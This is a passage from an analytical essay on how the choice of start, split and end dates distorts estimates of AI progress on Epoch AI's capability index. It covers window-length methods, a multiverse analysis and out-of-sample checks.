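The ECI records show some sign of a hump. A line fitted only to the seven records from o1 to Gemini 3 Pro rises 12.1 points a year, compared with 16.0 for the last two-year window. The one-off gain from the first reasoning models may account for part of the higher figure. But the shorter fit covers just 11 months, and its 95% interval of 8 to 16 reaches the higher figure.

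### Choosing the length

Pesaran and Timmermann recommend a minimum of two or three observations for each unknown parameter. A straight line has two parameters, a level and a slope, so it needs at least four to six observations. The first two ECI windows have five each.

An analyst can set the length of a rolling window in months or in records. The first seven ECI records took 28 months and the last seven took 11, so a window of seven records would cover less and less time. Its slopes would become noisier just when the apparent change occurred. A window of fixed duration avoids this, but it contains few records in periods when new records are rare.

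Pesaran and Timmermann use the data to choose the window length. They fit the model from every possible start date, test each fit on the latest observations, and keep the start date with the smallest forecast errors. They reserve a quarter of the sample for the test, which would be about four records for the ECI. They also try averaging the forecasts from all start dates instead of choosing one.

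In their simulations, averaging worked particularly well after small breaks. After large breaks, estimating the date of the break and then choosing a window worked better. Late breaks remained difficult to handle. When a large break came after 75 of 100 observations, the estimated date averaged observation 62, so a window starting there included data from before the break. They also discuss series with several breaks, which is relevant to the fast, slow, fast pattern in the ECI. If a rate returns to its earlier value, old observations can be more useful than recent ones.

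Rossi and Inoue (2012), in *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size*, treat window length as a nuisance parameter, one that affects the result but is of no interest in itself. They test over a range of lengths instead of looking for the best one. They found that studies of exchange rates used windows of 42 to 216 observations and usually reported results for only one length.

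In simulations where no forecasting model was truly better than its rival, trying five window lengths and reporting the best result raised a test's false-positive rate from a nominal 5% to more than 13%. Trying every length from 30 to 170 observations in a sample of 200 raised it to between 17.5% and 25.3%. These tests compare forecasts, so the percentages don't apply exactly to slopes of AI progress.

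Rossi and Inoue take the largest or the average test result across all window lengths and compare it with a threshold that accounts for trying many lengths. This method can also strengthen a finding. When they applied it to exchange rates, they found more evidence that economic models could beat a no-change forecast than the usual ten-year window had shown, because the models did best with short windows.

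### A grid of start and end dates

A rolling window has a fixed length, while a grid varies the start and end separately. This grid shows endpoint rates in ECI points per year, calculated from the same scores.

| Start | To GPT-4 Turbo, April 2024 | To o1, December 2024 | To GPT-5, August 2025 | To Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher, 8 December 2021 | 9.9 | 12.6 | 12.5 | 12.7 |
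| GLaM, 13 December 2021 | 7.9 | 11.0 | 11.2 | 11.4 |
| GPT-3.5, March 2022 | 4.2 | 8.6 | 9.2 | 9.6 |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 1.4 | 9.3 | 10.1 | 10.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, April 2024 | – | 21.8 | 17.1 | 16.6 |
| o1, December 2024 | – | – | 12.1 | 12.7 |

The apparent speedup depends on where an analyst starts and splits the series. With a split at GPT-4 Turbo, the later rate is 16.6 points a year. The earlier rate is 9.9 if the series starts with DeepMind's Gopher and 4.2 if it starts with GPT-3.5 three months later, so the apparent speedup is 1.7× or 4×. Starting with Google's GLaM, five days after Gopher, gives 2.1×. Starting with Gopher and splitting at o1 instead gives almost no change, with a rate of 12.6 before o1 and 12.7 from o1 to Gemini 3 Pro.

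Gopher is a particularly weak starting point because the 90% interval for its score runs from 82.3 to 109.5. Raising only that score from the bottom of the interval to the top lowers the estimated rate of progress from Gopher to GPT-4 Turbo from 19.2 to 7.6 points a year. With the lowest score, progress slowed slightly after April 2024, while with the highest score its rate more than doubled.

Fitted slopes, such as Epoch AI's, are less sensitive to a single bad score. A least-squares line through the seven records up to GPT-4 Turbo has a slope of 8.2, and the same changes to Gopher's score move it only between 7.5 and 11.2. But leaving out a group of early models can still change the slope a lot. Starting at GPT-3.5 removes three records and cuts it to 3.8.

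The grid also depends on when an analyst downloads the data. The older data list Gemini 1.5 Pro once, in May 2024, with a score of 132.3. Epoch AI's later table lists two versions, scoring 127.2 in May and 132.7 in September, which moves the record from May to September. This change lowers the rate from GPT-4 to the best model at the end of May 2024 from 5.4 points a year to 2.2.

### How misleading windows arise without intent

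The available data often determine the endpoints. Epoch AI usually leaves models from before 2023 out of its index because they have few benchmark scores, so most analysts who use the index start in 2023 by default.

The first model in any dataset also counts as a record, however weak it is. In the later table, that model is Meta's LLaMA-65B, which came out 18 days before GPT-4 and scores 109.7. The rate of progress up to GPT-4 Turbo is 15.9 points a year measured from LLaMA-65B, but 1.3 measured from GPT-4. Epoch AI sensibly does not count LLaMA-65B as a record, because GPT-3.5 had been much better a year earlier, but a program that only tracked the highest score so far would count it.

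Benchmarks that have become too easy affect the end of a series more than the beginning, because the latest models have the most perfect scores. A model that scores 100% on a test could be just above its level or far beyond it. In the formula behind the ECI, a perfect score implies infinite capability, so the analyst has to replace it with a slightly lower number. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, choosing 99.9% instead of 99% puts the model 2.3 units further above the benchmark's difficulty. Epoch AI changed the index to a Bayesian model in 2026. Barry (2026) says in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that this gives better-justified uncertainty estimates. Tim H (2026) points out in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the choice of replacement for a perfect score matters in the new version.

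Launches that attract attention prompt people to measure the trend. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* (2026) examines whether Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview marked the start of a faster trend, and Todd asked the same about a three-month period. A model that attracts such attention is likely to be well above the trend, so progress will tend to look fast in a window that ends with it. Eight months of progress in two is four times the usual pace. If the preceding 22 months had been normal, the same gain would raise the average pace over the full two years by only 25%.

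An analyst can do all this without trying several windows and reporting only one. *For Statistical Transparency* (2016) quotes the statisticians Gelman and Loken, who point out that a single analysis can still involve multiple comparisons, because the researcher might have made other choices if the data had been different. For example, if Mythos had been disappointing, fewer people would have calculated a rate ending with it.

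### The most striking of many windows

A made-up example shows how far selection can mislead. Suppose efficiency grows by a constant 2.7× a year, or 0.99 log points. An analyst has one observation a quarter for ten years, each typically off by a factor of two. The analyst splits the record into five two-year windows and fits a line to each.

The standard error of each slope is 0.43 log points a year. On average, the largest of five independent normal errors is 1.16 standard errors above zero, and the smallest is equally far below. The fastest window therefore averages 1.49 log points a year, or 4.4×, and the slowest averages 0.50, or 1.6×. The rate in the fastest window appears to be three times the rate in the slowest, measured in log points, although the true rate never changed. In half of such records the fastest window comes after the slowest, so progress appears to accelerate.

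A significance test that doesn't account for the search does not solve this, because at the usual 5% level it would find a significant difference between the fastest and slowest windows in about 29% of these records. The exaggeration would be worse if the analyst could also vary the windows' start dates and lengths. The 17 ECI records alone allow 136 pairs of endpoints, and 680 ways to measure a speedup by choosing a start, a split and an end.

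### Safeguards and their limits

Fixing the windows before seeing the results prevents the analyst from choosing the one with the most striking result. This works best for data that do not exist yet, because an analyst who chooses windows today for 2021–2025 already knows when GPT-4 and o1 came out. Even a window chosen blindly can be unrepresentative, and Steegen et al. (2016) point out that registering an analysis in advance does not show whether other reasonable choices would have given the same answer.

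Steegen et al. propose a multiverse analysis, which repeats the analysis for every reasonable combination of choices. They applied it to a study that reported a link between women's fertility and religiosity. The original analysis found a significant result (p = 0.012) in the study's first sample. When they varied how to define fertility and relationship status and which participants to exclude, only 7 of the 120 valid combinations gave a significant result in that sample. In the second sample, 88 of 210 did.

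A specification curve is a closely related tool. The analyst lists the defensible versions of an analysis, leaves out duplicates, plots the results with the choices behind them, and tests all the versions jointly. The next table is a small multiverse analysis for the ECI, in which every version ends with Gemini 3 Pro. Each figure is the endpoint rate after the split divided by the endpoint rate before it.

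| Start | Split at GPT-4 Turbo | Split at o1-mini | Split at o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 1.7× | 1.3× | 1.0× |
| GLaM | 2.1× | 1.5× | 1.2× |
| GPT-3.5 | 4.0× | 2.1× | 1.5× |
| GPT-4 | 12.3× | 2.1× | 1.4× |

The median is 1.6×. None of the 12 combinations shows a slowdown, so the direction of the change is more robust than its size. But the combinations share most of their data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than 12 separate results would be. Their agreement also depends on the end date, because the combination of Gopher and o1 would give a slight slowdown if the series ended with GPT-5.

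Someone still has to decide which versions of the analysis are reasonable, and adding many weak ones can make any result look fragile. Short et al. (2026) note that analytical choices are often defensible but rarely have a strong theoretical basis. There is a good case against the 12.3× figure for the ECI, because its baseline period covers little more than the year GPT-4 was in the lead. Steegen et al. recommend using the spread of results to identify which measurements need improving. Here, better scores for the models of 2021 and 2022 would help most. The multiverse should also include different choices of developer and of models. OpenAI's and Anthropic's trends broke at different times, as nostalgebraist found, and dprkay's redrawn graphs illustrate the effect of choosing different models.

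Dropping one observation at a time shows whether a result depends on a single model. For the seven records up to GPT-4 Turbo, the fitted slope stays between 7.1 and 9.0 whichever record the analyst drops. Dropping all three records before GPT-3.5 cuts it to 3.8, because no early records remain to keep the slope high. With so few models, it also helps to drop groups, such as all the models from one year or one developer. The analyst should remove a model before working out the records, because another model may then become a record. For example, without the March 2023 version of GPT-4, the June version would be a record.

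Scoring forecasts on later data is the strongest check against cherry-picked endpoints, because nobody can choose a window to suit results that don't exist yet. Epoch AI's expanding-window study could only simulate this with past data.

A line through Epoch AI's 13 records for reasoning models from September 2024 to June 2026 rises 14 points a year. Extended to September 2026, it gives about 166, the score Lee reports for GPT-6 Astra in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. By 11 November the line had reached 168, but Epoch AI reported a score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. An analyst would therefore have found progress on trend in September but about five months ahead of it in November.

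One high score is not enough to tell whether this is a jump or a faster trend. Changes to the index also make the comparison less certain. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol scores 161.1 in the earlier table and 162 in Lee's article.

### Applying the checks to returns to research

Estimates of r divide the growth of efficiency by the growth of research input, so a misleading window in either series affects the result. In the made-up example, where efficiency always grew 2.7× a year, suppose research input also grew steadily, at the 1.15 log points a year that Ho and Whitfill estimated for OpenAI. The correct ratio is 0.86. Using the slowest of the five windows gives 0.43 on average and using the fastest gives 1.30, so the choice of window alone can move the estimate across the threshold of 1.

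A grid for r should change the dates of both series together. Ten windows for each series make 100 pairs, but only ten pairs use the same years for both. The others should be left out, as Steegen et al. left out 60 of 180 combinations in their first sample because the choices contradicted one another. If the analyst expects research to affect efficiency after a delay, the input window can start earlier by that amount, but the delay should be chosen in advance and be the same for every window.

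A multiverse analysis of r should also vary the measure of research input, such as papers, staff or compute. An analyst who drops a year from one series should drop it from the other too. Rolling estimates of r will be noisier than rolling slopes because the input series has its own errors. A rise in this ratio may come from slower hiring as well as faster progress.

For the forecast test, the analyst would fit the model to data up to one date, then predict later efficiency from the research input recorded after that date. Like a rolling window, this test needs efficiency measurements from several dates, which most published estimates of r lack.
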